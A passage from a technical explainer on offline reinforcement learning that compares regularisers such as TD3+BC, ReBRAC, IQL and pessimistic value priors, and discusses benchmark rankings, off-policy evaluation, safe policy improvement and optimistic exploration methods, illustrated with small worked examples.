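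TD3+BC leaves the critic alone and changes the policy's objective. "BC" stands for behaviour cloning, another name for imitation. For each recorded state and action a, the policy π maximises

w · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where w sets the weight of the value estimate. In practice the method also rescales the Q-values, which this example ignores. With w = 1, the average scores are 0.45 for low speed, 0.60 for medium and 0.15 for high, because high speed is a long way from what the operators usually did. The agent chooses medium speed for any w between 0.5 and 3.25. Below that range it copies the most common action, and above it the false estimate for high speed prevails.

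The penalty depends on distance, not on whether anyone has tried the action. If the untried speed were 0.6 on the dial instead of 1, its score would be 0.71, and the agent would choose it.

ReBRAC adds a second penalty, which lowers the critic's target when the policy's action in the next state differs from the recorded one. If the policy would choose high speed where the operator chose low, a coefficient of 0.1 lowers the value passed back by 0.1. That coefficient is the highest in the range Jackson and colleagues list, so the effect is often small. *Flow Q-Learning* (2025) describes the penalty on the policy as generally far more important than the one on the critic.

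ReBRAC also uses larger networks, larger batches and layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) describes TD3+BC as roughly ReBRAC without these additions, with the critic penalty set to zero and the policy penalty left untuned. If ReBRAC scores higher than TD3+BC, that is therefore not clear evidence that the critic penalty works.

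### Learning only from recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never evaluates the critic on actions that are missing from the data. It trains a separate state value V on the Q-values of recorded actions, and uses V in the targets instead of a maximum over all actions. The training minimises the squared difference between Q and V, with weight τ where Q is above V and 1 − τ where it is below, which makes V an expectile of the Q-values. In the pump example, τ = 0.5 gives the ordinary average, 0.56, and τ = 0.9 gives 0.71. As τ approaches 1, V approaches 0.8, the best recorded value, because the calculation does not use the critic's guess for high speed.

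Advantage-weighted regression then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(η(Q − V)) so that better actions count for more. The pump's policy chooses medium speed 38% of the time with η = 3 and 83% of the time with η = 10.

This protects against overestimating actions that are missing from the data, but not rare actions that happened to turn out well. In the machine's log, the two lucky runs of a worn machine inflate IQL's estimate for running one. With τ = 0.9, IQL values running a worn machine at 8.50 and servicing it at 8.04, although the true values are 4.43 and 7.63. With η = 3, its policy runs a worn machine 45% of the time, compared with 17% in the log.

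### A prior that expects low returns

Valdettaro and Faisal (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimistic Value Priors*, proposed replacing a neutral, uniform prior with one that assumes every action has a low value, and updating it with the data. Valdettaro, Li and Faisal (2026), in *Conservative Value Priors*, developed the theory and a version for larger problems. The agent still maximises the average value given the data, as a Bayesian planner does, and its caution comes entirely from the prior.

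In a one-step problem with a normal prior and normal errors, the estimate for an action with n records is

(n · average reward + λμ)/(n + λ)

where μ is now the prior mean and λ is the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the prior. This is the pseudo-count formula again, with λ imaginary records that each earned μ. With μ = 0 and λ = 1, the pump's estimates are 0.49, 0.76 and 0, so the agent chooses medium speed. With μ = 1, high speed would keep an estimate of 1 and win.

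A low prior also works in a case where the uniform prior failed. In the version of the 1,000-arm bandit where the well-tested arm pays out half the time, two imaginary pulls with one success gave a lucky arm an estimate of 0.67. If both imaginary pulls are failures, the estimate is 0.33 and the agent keeps the well-tested arm at 0.50. Another arm would need only three successes in a row to overtake the well-tested arm, whereas the lower confidence bound required at least 19. The agent's caution depends on the prior's mean and weight, which someone still has to choose.

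In problems with several steps, the theory depends on which values the data determine. Valdettaro and colleagues call a state-action pair "supported" if the log contains enough transitions to calculate its value under the policy. An action can appear in the log and still be unsupported if it leads to a state where the log doesn't record what happens next. The log then determines the differences between values along that path, but only the prior sets their overall level.

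For deterministic problems with a finite table of values, Valdettaro and colleagues prove that for any dataset and policy there is a prior, with a low enough mean and a large enough variance, that has two effects:

- every supported pair has a higher estimate than every unsupported pair;
- every supported estimate is within a chosen error ε of the truth.

The agent therefore chooses a supported action wherever one exists, and it chooses the best of them if that action's true value exceeds the others' by more than 2ε. The proof does not provide a practical way to find such a prior in a large problem and does not cover random transitions such as the machine's breakdowns.

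One practical rule is to subtract the lowest observed reward from all rewards and set the prior mean to zero. If no lower reward is possible, no true value can then be negative. But if episodes can end, subtracting it favours longer episodes, and an entropy bonus can have the same effect.

In a small maze experiment, the data contained four moves from each of 100 positions, including moves into areas with no further records. An exact version of the method reached the goal and avoided those moves. A penalty for unfamiliar actions would not have discouraged them, because they were in the data.

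The deep version adds α · (Q(s, a) − μ)² to the critic's loss, for actions sampled from the policy. Unlike CQL, it pulls the value of an untried action toward a fixed level, μ, so the value does not keep falling. On 15 D4RL locomotion datasets it averaged 76.9, compared with 68.9 for IQL, 67.6 for TD3+BC and 67.3 for CQL. Its lead over IQL was large on data from random policies (22.3 to 8.8) and almost disappeared on expert data. MCQ, a more complex method that also models the behaviour policy, averaged 79.2.

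These comparisons give the new method an advantage because Valdettaro and colleagues tuned it separately for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment. They used α ranging from 0.00001 to 0.1 and took the other methods' scores from a 2022 paper. In the one task where they varied α systematically, weakening the regularisation improved results until training became unstable.

### Rankings under matched tuning

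Jackson and colleagues gave every method the same number of trial episodes to choose its settings, and kept the range of settings the same for all datasets. Only three of their nine datasets were from locomotion. The others involved a robot hand, a simulated kitchen and two kinds of maze.

No method did well on every dataset. ReBRAC scored highest on five datasets for at least some number of trials, and IQL did so on four. The original papers on the model-based methods MOPO, MOReL and COMBO tested them only on locomotion. On the non-locomotion datasets, these methods ranked no higher than sixth of ten and never beat imitation.

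Conservative Q-learning (CQL) has lost more of its reputation than the other methods here. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues reported that it often achieved two to five times the return of earlier methods. Jackson and colleagues later left it out of their unified algorithm because they judged its performance too poor to justify its complexity.

Its decline depends partly on the implementation, as three sets of results for the same eight locomotion datasets show. The first is from CORL, a 2023 code library, and is reprinted in *UNIQ* (2026). The second is from Jackson and colleagues' implementations, before any matched tuning. The third is from *In-Context Compositional Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

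| Method | CORL | Jackson and colleagues | In-context paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 52.2 | 54.0 | 53.8 |
| TD3+BC | 80.4 | 79.1 | 65.6 |
| CQL | 82.5 | 63.6 | 77.5 |
| IQL | 86.3 | 83.3 | 76.6 |
| SAC-N | 86.4 | 90.2 | – |
| EDAC | 96.8 | 92.7 | – |
| ReBRAC | 94.6 | 92.9 | 75.9 |

The scores for imitation hardly differ across the three columns, but ReBRAC leads CQL by 12 points in the first and 29 in the second, and trails it slightly in the third. On medium-quality Hopper data, ReBRAC scores 102.3 to CQL's 59.1 in the first column, 101.8 to 7.6 in the second, and 60.6 to 58.0 in the third. These differences between implementations are larger than the gains reported for most new methods.

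Recent papers have not settled the ranking. *UNIQ* takes all its baseline scores from CORL, and *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes most of its scores from earlier publications. *UNIQ*'s method averages 85.2 on nine locomotion datasets, below the 89.7 the paper lists for ReBRAC and the 92.9 its figures give for EDAC. The matched comparison from 2025 is therefore better evidence than these newer tables. It supports ReBRAC and IQL as the methods to beat, with no clear winner between them.

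### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

A high benchmark score does not necessarily mean the agent learned accurate values. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained offline agents after replacing every reward with zero, a random number or its negative. On Hopper data, the resulting policies often did much better than both the behaviour policy and imitation, and sometimes better than agents trained with the true rewards. These policies also kept the robot upright for longer. Li and colleagues found similar effects with several algorithms, including CQL and IQL, on dozens of datasets.

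Pessimistic value iteration on the machine's log shows how this can happen. If we set every reward to zero, keep the margin of 1/√n, and remove the rule that stops estimates from falling below zero, a good machine is worth −1.68. For a worn machine, servicing is worth −1.83 and running −2.35. The log has no records of servicing a good machine, so that action gets the full margin of 10. The agent therefore runs a good machine and services a worn one, which is the best policy, even though it has no information about what running earns. It finds this policy because it follows the well-recorded actions, and the operators had usually made the right choice.

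Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay where there are data a "survival instinct". They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent approximately maximises whatever reward it is given, subject to staying within the data over the long term. If all policies that stay within the data in this way are good, the agent does well even with a wrong reward. Imitation does not consider where an action leads, so it can copy a recorded action that takes the agent to a state with no further records.

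Many datasets are biased in this helpful way. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to reach a key while avoiding lava. Recording stopped early whenever the agent touched the lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. Pessimism favours paths with long records, and here those paths led to the key. Hopper may be similar, since falling ends an episode early.

Li and colleagues suggest also testing each algorithm with wrong rewards to separate the two effects. If the score hardly changes, the benchmark is a poor test of how well the agent uses rewards. They also note that broader data can make an agent more sensitive to errors in the reward, because more policies then stay within the data. If the data mostly contain unwanted behaviour, the bias may cause a pessimistic agent to fail even with the correct reward.

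### From values to a policy

Park and colleagues argued in 2024 that the bottleneck is often extracting a policy from the values, rather than learning the values. In the pump example, IQL correctly values medium speed at 0.8 and low speed at 0.5, but with η = 3 its policy earns only 0.61 on average, compared with 0.56 for imitation and 0.80 for the best action. A better critic would not help, because the values are already exact.

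The form of the policy can also hurt performance. If the policy network outputs a single bell curve over dial settings, the curve's centre may lie between low and medium speed, at a setting nobody has tried. IQL's policy can still take an unrecorded action like this, even though its critic is trained without evaluating any.

Jackson and colleagues provide related evidence with TD3-AWR, a hybrid of ReBRAC and IQL. It keeps ReBRAC's critic objective and still trains the policy to choose actions with high estimated values, but it replaces plain imitation with IQL's weighted version, so the policy imitates good recorded actions more closely than bad ones. Under matched tuning, TD3-AWR did better than ReBRAC at every number of trials on six of the nine datasets, and worse at every number on one. It did better than IQL at every number of trials on seven.

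The change affected only the policy's objective, which supports the view that policy extraction matters. However, the change does not isolate extraction completely, because ReBRAC's critic targets use the policy's own actions, so changing the policy also changes what the critic learns.

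## Choosing a regulariser and its strength from fixed data

Every regulariser has a strength setting, such as a planning discount factor, a number of imaginary records or the size of a margin. Even the pair-specific weights of Rathnam and colleagues, which need no tuning, depend on a chosen prior. The obvious way to choose a setting is to train a policy at each one and run them all, but offline learning rules that out. The machine's 62-hour log illustrates the difficulty. The table shows the results of pessimistic value iteration with margins of different sizes, starting from a good machine:

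| Margin | Estimated value | Choice for a worn machine | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Run | 4.74 |
| 0.2/√n | 8.99 | Run | 4.74 |
| 1/√n | 6.79 | Service | 8.47 |
| 4/√n | 1.75 | Service | 8.47 |
| 13/√n | 0 | No preference | Depends on how the agent breaks ties |

Someone with only the log can't see the last column. Choosing the setting with the highest estimated value would mean using no margin, and choosing the one with the lowest would leave the agent without a preference.

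Most offline papers avoid the problem by reporting results for the best settings, according to *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023). Someone who cannot test policies freely can instead work through these steps:

1. Count the records for each state and action, and estimate the behaviour policy.
2. Find the actions that each candidate policy would take but the data lack.
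3. Compare the candidates with plain imitation.
4. Choose the strength.
5. Decide whether to deploy the result.

### What the log can and cannot support

In the machine example, the estimated behaviour policy runs a worn machine 17% of the time, but this estimate rests on only twelve records, so the true figure could plausibly be between 2% and 48%.

The log may also omit something the operators knew. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that choices in observational data often depend on unrecorded factors that also affect the outcome. If the operators ran a worn machine only when it sounded healthy, and nobody logged the sound, running worn machines would look safer than it is, even with thousands of records.

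The candidates in the table differ only in what they do with a worn machine, and only two records support running it. The choice of margin therefore depends on how often worn machines break, which an engineer may be able to estimate without any reinforcement learning. With continuous actions, one can instead measure the average squared difference between the policy's actions and the recorded ones on held-out data.

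The estimated behaviour policy also serves as the imitation policy. In the machine example it obtains 7.70, so a candidate is worth its extra risk only if there is good reason to expect it to obtain more.

### Importance sampling

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's value from data that another policy collected. Importance sampling does this by multiplying each episode's return by the product of the ratios π(a | s)/b(a | s) over all its steps, where π is the candidate policy and b the behaviour policy, and then averaging over all episodes. The estimate is unbiased if the behaviour probabilities are correct and b has a nonzero probability of taking every action that π might take.

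The importance-sampling estimate can have enormous variance. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps, and the candidate policy always takes the same action in a given state. An episode matches the candidate's choices with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. A log of 10,000 episodes has about a 99% chance of containing no match, in which case the estimate is zero. If there is one match, its weight of about a million makes the estimate roughly 105 times that episode's return.

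Weighting each reward only by the ratios up to that step improves the estimate. About 312 of the 10,000 episodes match the candidate for the first five steps, and about 10 match it for the first ten, so the estimate uses some data on early rewards but almost none on late ones. Importance sampling works much better for a candidate close to the behaviour policy. If the operators take the candidate's action 90% of the time, about 1,200 of the 10,000 episodes match it at every step.

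*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that horizon length was the main cause of poor estimates across evaluation methods. Variance can be a problem even with a lot of data. *D4RL* (2020) cites a 2017 advertising competition that had an exceptionally large dataset, yet the estimates varied so much that the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline.

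Errors in the behaviour probabilities add to the problem. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) obtained more accurate estimates with the true probabilities than earlier work had with estimated ones. Online shops and music services can easily log these probabilities, but logs of human decisions usually lack them.

### Fitted Q-evaluation and learned models

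Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) is fitted Q-iteration with the policy held fixed. Its targets use the value of the action the candidate policy would take instead of the maximum over all actions, but its estimates still bootstrap from actions that the data may lack. Model-based evaluation learns a model from the logged data and simulates the candidate policy in it.

On the machine's log, both methods assign a value of 10 to the policy of always running the machine and 8.47 to the best policy, so they rank the wrong policy higher. Their estimates contain the same error as the planner's because they use the same two lucky runs. Holding back part of the log for evaluation would not help, because no part of it contains a breakdown.

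Subtracting a margin of 1/√n during evaluation lowers the two estimates to 4.95 and 6.79, which ranks the policies correctly. But someone has to choose that margin too. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a chicken-and-egg situation, because the evaluator used for tuning needs tuning itself. *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee* (2022) states that there is no reason to expect the second tuning problem to be easier than the first. Zhang and Jiang developed a selection method without settings of its own, which worked on Atari games. With continuous actions, poor critics made it less reliable, so they combined it with off-policy evaluation.

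The two evaluators tend to fail differently. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) compared them on several simulated robot tasks. FQE severely overestimated poor policies where it did worse, while the learned model gave all policies similar values where it did worse. Disagreement between the two is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is only weak evidence that their estimates are right, as the machine example shows.

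Rare, extreme rewards are a further problem for evaluators that minimise squared error. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) tested such rewards in 400 simulated trials. Its method, which estimates the quantiles of the return, gave estimates within 0.2 of zero in every trial, while a notable share of the squared-error estimates fell outside that range.

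### How well offline selection works

Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained 256 policies per task with different settings and ran each one for 100 episodes to find its true value. They used imitation, CRR (which favours recorded actions with high estimated values) and D4PG (which does nothing to keep the policy near the data). The critics overestimated values on every task, most of all for D4PG. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG's policies had the highest estimated values but performed worst.

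Re-estimating the values with FQE greatly reduced the overestimation but did not remove it. Paine and colleagues measured the rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimated order matches the true order and about 0 if the two are unrelated. The rank correlation was above 0.9 on most tasks for imitation and CRR, but it was low for D4PG on the humanoid tasks. FQE was not very sensitive to how long it was trained, but how to choose its other settings remained an open problem.

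Fu and colleagues found that such good rankings depend on the data. Rank correlation was 0.69 on tasks with broad data and policies trained offline from those data, but 0.25 on tasks where the data were often narrower and most policies came from separate online training. Because the data and the policies both differed, the comparison does not show which mattered more. No evaluator came close to perfect estimates, and the best choice depended on the purpose. On the harder tasks, one version of FQE had the smallest errors, but importance sampling ranked the policies better.

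Offline evaluation is therefore less reliable for policies that regularisation has not kept near the data, and these are the most important to reject. The same kinds of evaluator are still standard baselines, for example in *STITCH-OPE* (2025).

### When a few trials are possible

Which method is best depends on how many policies someone can test. If one setting in ten produces a policy that scores 100 and the rest score 50, a paper that gives the best score across all settings reports 100. Someone who can test only one policy, chosen at random, gets 55 on average, and someone who can test five and keep the best gets about 70.

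Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, applied this calculation to published results. For the Hopper robot, the expected scores of the best policy tested were:

| Policies tested | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1,794 | 2,057 | 2,179 | – | – | – |
| Conservative Q-learning | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,072 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
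| MOPO | 11 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 46 | 78 |

Imitation had only three settings, so its score could not rise above 2,179. Conservative Q-learning still scored lower than imitation after four tests but higher after eight. Readers would miss this reversal if a paper reported only final scores. Imitation was also competitive when few tests were allowed in simulated finance, energy management and industrial control.

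Kurenkov and Kolesnikov also compared ways to choose which policies to test. No method was best in every case, and choosing at random was often competitive when only a few policies could be tested. Preferring policies whose actions were close to the recorded ones worked reasonably well in two of the environments. This preference in effect adds a little more regularisation after training.

Their calculation assumes that a test reveals a policy's true value. The protocol Jackson and colleagues introduced in 2025 is more realistic, because each trial gives the return from a single episode. It samples eight trained policies and treats them as the arms of a bandit. After any number of trials, it selects the policy with the highest estimated return and records that policy's true average return.

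More trials sometimes made the choice worse. On medium-quality Hopper data, ReBRAC produced "distractor policies", which had lower average returns than the best policies but higher maximum returns. Suppose a steady policy always scores 80, while a distractor scores 100 in 30% of episodes and 40 in the rest, for an average of 58. After one episode each, the distractor outscores the steady policy 30% of the time. With five such distractors, at least one does so 83% of the time. This is maximisation bias again, in the choice between finished policies. The remedy is to repeat the trials of the leading candidates.

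The earlier advice to prefer imitation when trials are few may be out of date, because Kurenkov and Kolesnikov tested neither ReBRAC nor IQL, the two strongest established methods in the 2025 comparison. But no method was best on every dataset, so imitation is still worth including.

### Signs of a badly set strength

With too little regularisation, value estimates may be impossibly high or keep rising, and the policy often chooses actions with few or no records. The critic may also give much higher values than FQE does, and small changes to the data can reverse the policy's decisions. For example, adding one imaginary breakdown to the two runs of a worn machine makes the certainty-equivalent planner switch to servicing the machine. With a margin of 1/√n, the agent services it with or without the added breakdown.

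With too much regularisation, the value estimates for different actions become almost equal or fall to the lowest possible value. If the penalty is for departing from the data, the policy copies the behaviour policy even when many records favour another action, and it may hardly change when the rewards change. Too strong a uniform prior on actions makes the agent act almost at random, and too low a planning discount factor makes it ignore delayed benefits.

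Some of these signs can be used to choose a setting. *RAMBO-RL* (2022), which describes the adversarial model-based method, chose the setting with the lowest sum of the average value estimate at the end of training and the variance of that average over the last 100 iterations. Tuning with real trials gave better results. The rule penalises inflated and unstable estimates, but it cannot detect excessive regularisation, because a stronger penalty generally lowers the estimates whether or not the policy improves. On the machine's log, it would select the margin of 13/√n. Such a rule is safe only if the range of settings already excludes excessive ones.

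### Safe policy improvement and the decision to deploy

If a bad policy would be harmful, the aim may be to do at least as well as the behaviour policy instead of finding the best one. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposed a method for this called SPIBB. For any state-action pair with fewer records than a threshold, SPIBB copies the behaviour policy's probability. It gives the remaining probability in that state to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

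In the machine example, any threshold above two makes SPIBB keep running a worn machine 17% of the time, as the operators did, and it obtains 7.70. With a threshold of two or less, it relies on the two lucky runs, always runs the machine and obtains 4.74. No threshold leads to the best policy, because SPIBB cannot reduce the use of a rarely tried action. A variant can reduce that use but not increase it. If both runs had ended in breakdowns, the variant would stop running worn machines, while the original would continue. The variant has no safety guarantee, but Laroche and colleagues found it even safer than the original in their experiments.

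In tests on 100,000 random datasets per experiment, SPIBB did better than the competing methods on both the average result and the average of the worst 1%. But its formal guarantee needs far more data than most logs contain. For the machine, a 95% guarantee of losing no more than 1 relative to the operators would require a threshold of about 2.4 million records, before allowing for any estimated gain. In practice, the threshold is one more setting to choose. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) used a threshold of ten because it seemed the best compromise in its experiments.

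A stricter rule is to deploy a candidate only if a lower bound on its value exceeds the estimated value of the behaviour policy. This rule can reject good policies. On the machine's log, the operators' estimated value is about 8.5, slightly too high because the log contains no breakdowns. With a margin of 1/√n, the best policy has a pessimistic estimate of only 6.79, so it fails the test. In the experiments of Laroche and colleagues, two competing methods failed their safety tests every time. If every candidate fails, one can keep the behaviour policy, collect more records of the disputed action, or run a limited trial if a failure would be tolerable.

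## What caution costs when exploration is hard

In a hard-exploration task, the reward comes only after a long sequence of actions that random behaviour almost never produces. Caution can make an agent miss this reward in two ways. Its data may include a distant reward that it does not pursue, or it may never find the reward. More data and a longer planning horizon solve the first problem but not the second.

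### A known reward that is far away

Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 0.1 with its next action, or walk down a corridor and collect a reward of 1 with its tenth. Collecting either reward ends the episode, and the agent knows all this. With a discount factor of γ, the near reward is worth 0.1 and the far one is worth γ⁹, so the far one is better when γ is above about 0.77.

If the task has γ = 0.9, the far reward is worth 0.39. An agent that plans with a discount factor of 0.7 values it at only 0.04, so it takes the near reward and loses 0.29. If the far reward came with the hundredth action, even an agent that plans with a discount factor of 0.97 would take the near reward.

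Margins for uncertainty have a similar effect because they add up along the corridor. With γ = 0.9 and a margin of b on every action, they lower the estimated value of going for the far reward by 6.5b and that of taking the near one by only b. The agent chooses the far reward only if b is below about 0.052. If the margin is 1/√n for an action recorded n times, this requires about 370 records of every action along the way.

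Caution hinders the agent less as it collects more records in the corridor, because the margins shrink and the agent can plan with a higher discount factor.

### A reward the agent has never seen

Now suppose the corridor is a chain of 20 steps with two actions at each. One action moves the agent to the next step and the other ends the episode. The agent receives a reward only at the last step. An agent that acts at random reaches the end on average once in 2²⁰ episodes, or about once in a million. After 100,000 episodes, it has a 9% chance of having found the reward. Until it does, every recorded reward is zero, so every value estimate is zero at any discount factor.

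A pessimistic agent can do even worse than a random one. If leaving the chain at the first step gives a reward of 0.01, the agent will eventually see that reward often enough for its lower bound on the value of leaving to rise above zero. Its lower bound for continuing stays at zero, the lowest possible return. The agent then always leaves and never collects the data that would show its mistake.

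An agent can get stuck like this even without a deliberate penalty. *Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 0.1 and 1. The agent starts with both estimates at zero and always takes the action with the higher estimate, so its first choice is random. If it picks the worse action, that action's estimate rises above zero and the agent never tries the other. This happens half the time, and the agent then receives 0.9 less reward than it could on every step.

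### Optimism under uncertainty

The standard remedy online is to rank actions by an upper confidence bound, which is an estimate plus a margin. Researchers call this optimism in the face of uncertainty. Suppose the agent on the 20-step chain remembers what each action did and gives every untried action the highest possible value. It fails at most 20 times before it reaches the end, because each failure rules out one wrong action, and the agent does not repeat that action while it can still reach an untried one.

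Optimism works online because an agent tries the actions it overrates and corrects those estimates, whereas it avoids the actions it underrates and never corrects them. Offline, the agent cannot try actions to correct its overestimates, so it subtracts from its value estimates the margin for uncertainty that it would add online.

In the 1,000-arm bandit, a margin of 2.23/√n gives the well-tested arm an upper bound of 1.01 and an arm that gave a reward on its only pull an upper bound of 3.23. An agent that had to choose an arm offline by upper bound would pick a lucky arm and average 0.01 per pull from then on. An online agent would start with the same lucky arms, but a typical bad arm's upper bound would fall below the well-tested arm's after about five pulls. The agent would waste roughly 4,000 pulls before settling on the well-tested arm.

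Rashid and colleagues list several provably efficient algorithms that apply this principle to problems whose states can be stored in a table. They include R-MAX, UCRL2 and UCBVI, which learn a model, and UCB-H, a form of Q-learning. Posterior sampling is a Bayesian alternative. The agent draws a model at random from those plausible given the data, follows that model's best policy for a while, and then draws again. Averaged over the prior, this does as well as any optimistic algorithm, up to a constant factor.

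### Why neural networks start out pessimistic

UCB-H starts every Q-value at the highest possible return. Deep agents usually start with Q-values near zero, as a side effect of standard network initialisation, and zero is the lowest possible value if rewards are never negative.

Raising the network's initial output does not solve this, because training on a few states also changes the output for states the agent has never visited. Rashid and colleagues trained ten small networks, all with high initial outputs, on a handful of points. The outputs elsewhere also changed, and differently in each network.

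Their method, OPIQ, keeps the optimism outside the network. It counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state, N(s, a), and uses

Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C/(N(s, a) + 1)^M

where C sets the size of the bonus and M how quickly it fades. With C = 1 and M = 2, the bonus is 1 for an untried action, 0.25 after one try and 0.11 after two. In the two-action example, the worse action has a Q⁺ of 0.35 after one try and the untried one has 1, so the agent tries the better action next.

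OPIQ uses Q⁺ both when it chooses an action and when it computes its targets. In action selection, the bonus makes the agent try new actions in its current state. In the targets, it raises the value of earlier states, so the agent also returns to states where it has not yet tried every action.

Earlier methods added a count-based bonus to the reward instead. This bonus raises the estimated values only of actions the agent has already taken, so in the two-action example it makes the worse action look even better. But OPIQ also needs a reward bonus if outcomes are random. Suppose one action has a 10% chance of giving a reward of 1 and another always gives 0.01. With C = 1 and M = 2, an agent without the reward bonus stops trying the first action after nine failures in a row, which happens 39% of the time.

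For problems with a table of states and episodes of H steps, Rashid and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the total reward lost compared with always following the best policy. If M is at least 1, then with probability at least 1 − p the regret over T steps is at most of the order of

√(H⁴ · S · A · T · log(SAT/p))

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. This matches UCB-H, even though every Q-value starts at zero. Since the total grows with √T, the average loss per step shrinks toward zero.

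The deep version needs approximate counts, because a game screen rarely repeats exactly. If the method distinguishes too many screens, everything looks new, and if it distinguishes too few, the agent fails to recognise unexplored places. For the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the researchers shrank each frame to 11 by 8 pixels with eight shades of grey and counted how often each reduced frame appeared.

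They tested OPIQ on three tasks with rare rewards:

- In a 100-state chain, the agent could collect 0.001 at the near end or 1 at the far end. OPIQ did better than the comparison methods. An agent with only the reward bonus could not find the far end reliably, and agents trained with a constant subtracted from every reward settled for the 0.001.
- In a maze with a single reward at the goal, only OPIQ and its reduced versions found the goal within a million steps.
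- In *Montezuma's Revenge*, OPIQ reliably explored 12 rooms, more than any comparison method, and scored higher.

The chain involves both drawbacks of caution. The far reward is worth seeking at the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, but at a discount factor below about 0.94, even an agent that knew the whole chain would prefer the reward of 0.001.

In the maze, the agent failed without the bonus, and adding it to action selection alone was enough for the agent to succeed. The best settings used a bonus of 100 for choosing actions but only 0.01 in the targets, so the agent did best with a lot of optimism when acting and very little when estimating values. This evidence is limited because the researchers reported the best of many settings for each method, and the *Montezuma's Revenge* results come from four runs at a quarter of the usual training length.

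### Why an entropy bonus does not search

An entropy bonus also makes an agent try different actions, but it doesn't depend on what the agent has already tried. On the 20-step chain, the policy with the highest entropy chooses uniformly at random at every step. It reaches the end only once in a million attempts, and it searches the same way after 100,000 failures as it did at the start. In *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration*, Flennerhag, Wang and colleagues (2020) say that greedy and entropy-maximising policies cannot explore in a coordinated way over many steps.

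Their alternative trains a separate policy to explore, using the agent's uncertainty about values as its reward. That policy can learn a long route to states whose values are uncertain, while the main policy learns from the same records and still maximises the real reward. They measure uncertainty by how much several critics disagree about the error on a recorded transition, because uncertainty about a value depends on all the states that might follow. If a critic overestimates every value by 5 and γ is 0.99, the overestimates of the current and next values nearly cancel, so the error on the transition is biased by only −0.05.

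Entropy has another weakness when actions are continuous. Policies usually sample from a bell curve around a preferred action, so they are equally likely to try actions on either side. Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) point out in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* that the policy has often just come from one of those sides, so more samples there are largely wasted.

Undirected randomness can still be enough when useful rewards are nearby, as when the Hopper robot learned to lean forward.

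### The dispute over pessimistic critics

Most actor-critic agents that learn online also use pessimistic value estimates. TD3 and SAC train two critics and compute targets from the lower of the two estimates. This method, called clipped double Q-learning, developed from Double Q-learning. The policy then learns to maximise a rough lower bound on value.

Ciosek and colleagues argue that training a policy to maximise a lower bound on value causes "pessimistic underexploration". If the lower bound has a false peak, the policy moves there and its bell curve of actions narrows around it. The agent then rarely takes the more distant actions that would reveal the error. An entropy bonus keeps the curve from collapsing completely but doesn't direct the agent away from the false peak. If an upper bound has a false peak, the agent is drawn to the overestimated actions, and their results correct the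 estimate.

Their method, OAC, uses two critics to compute both a cautious value and an optimistic one. If the critics estimate an action's value at 4 and 6, their average is 5 and their spread, half the difference, is 1. Subtracting the spread from the average gives 4, the cautious value used in the targets. Adding a multiple of the spread gives the optimistic value, which OAC uses only to choose actions during training. To choose them, OAC shifts the centre of the main policy's bell curve in the direction that raises the optimistic value, while limiting the KL divergence from the main policy to δ. With one action dimension, the shift is √(2δ) standard deviations, so δ = 0.02 moves the centre by a fifth of a standard deviation.

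Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that an optimistic version of their agent did better on HalfCheetah and a pessimistic version did better on Hopper. Their method, TOP, therefore uses a two-armed bandit to choose between optimism and pessimism before each episode. The pessimistic option is a cautious value estimate. The optimistic option is the average of the two critics, which they count as optimistic because maximisation bias already makes it too high. The bandit becomes more likely to repeat a choice if the episode's return is higher than the previous episode's.

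The table gives average returns over ten runs of a million steps. "Switching only" is TOP without its other change, which is to have the critics predict a distribution of returns:

| Task | TD3 | SAC | OAC | Switching only | TOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,566 | 10,815 | 11,723 | 12,477 | 13,144 |
| Hopper | 3,390 | 2,237 | 2,896 | 3,458 | 3,688 |
| Ant | 4,242 | 3,421 | 4,761 | 6,096 | 6,336 |
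| Humanoid | 5,386 | 5,315 | 5,349 | 5,445 | 5,899 |

Switching between optimism and pessimism accounts for most of the improvement over TD3 on HalfCheetah and Ant, but little of it on Humanoid. The best degree of optimism can also change during training. On Ant, the agent became more pessimistic for about half the run, then more optimistic.

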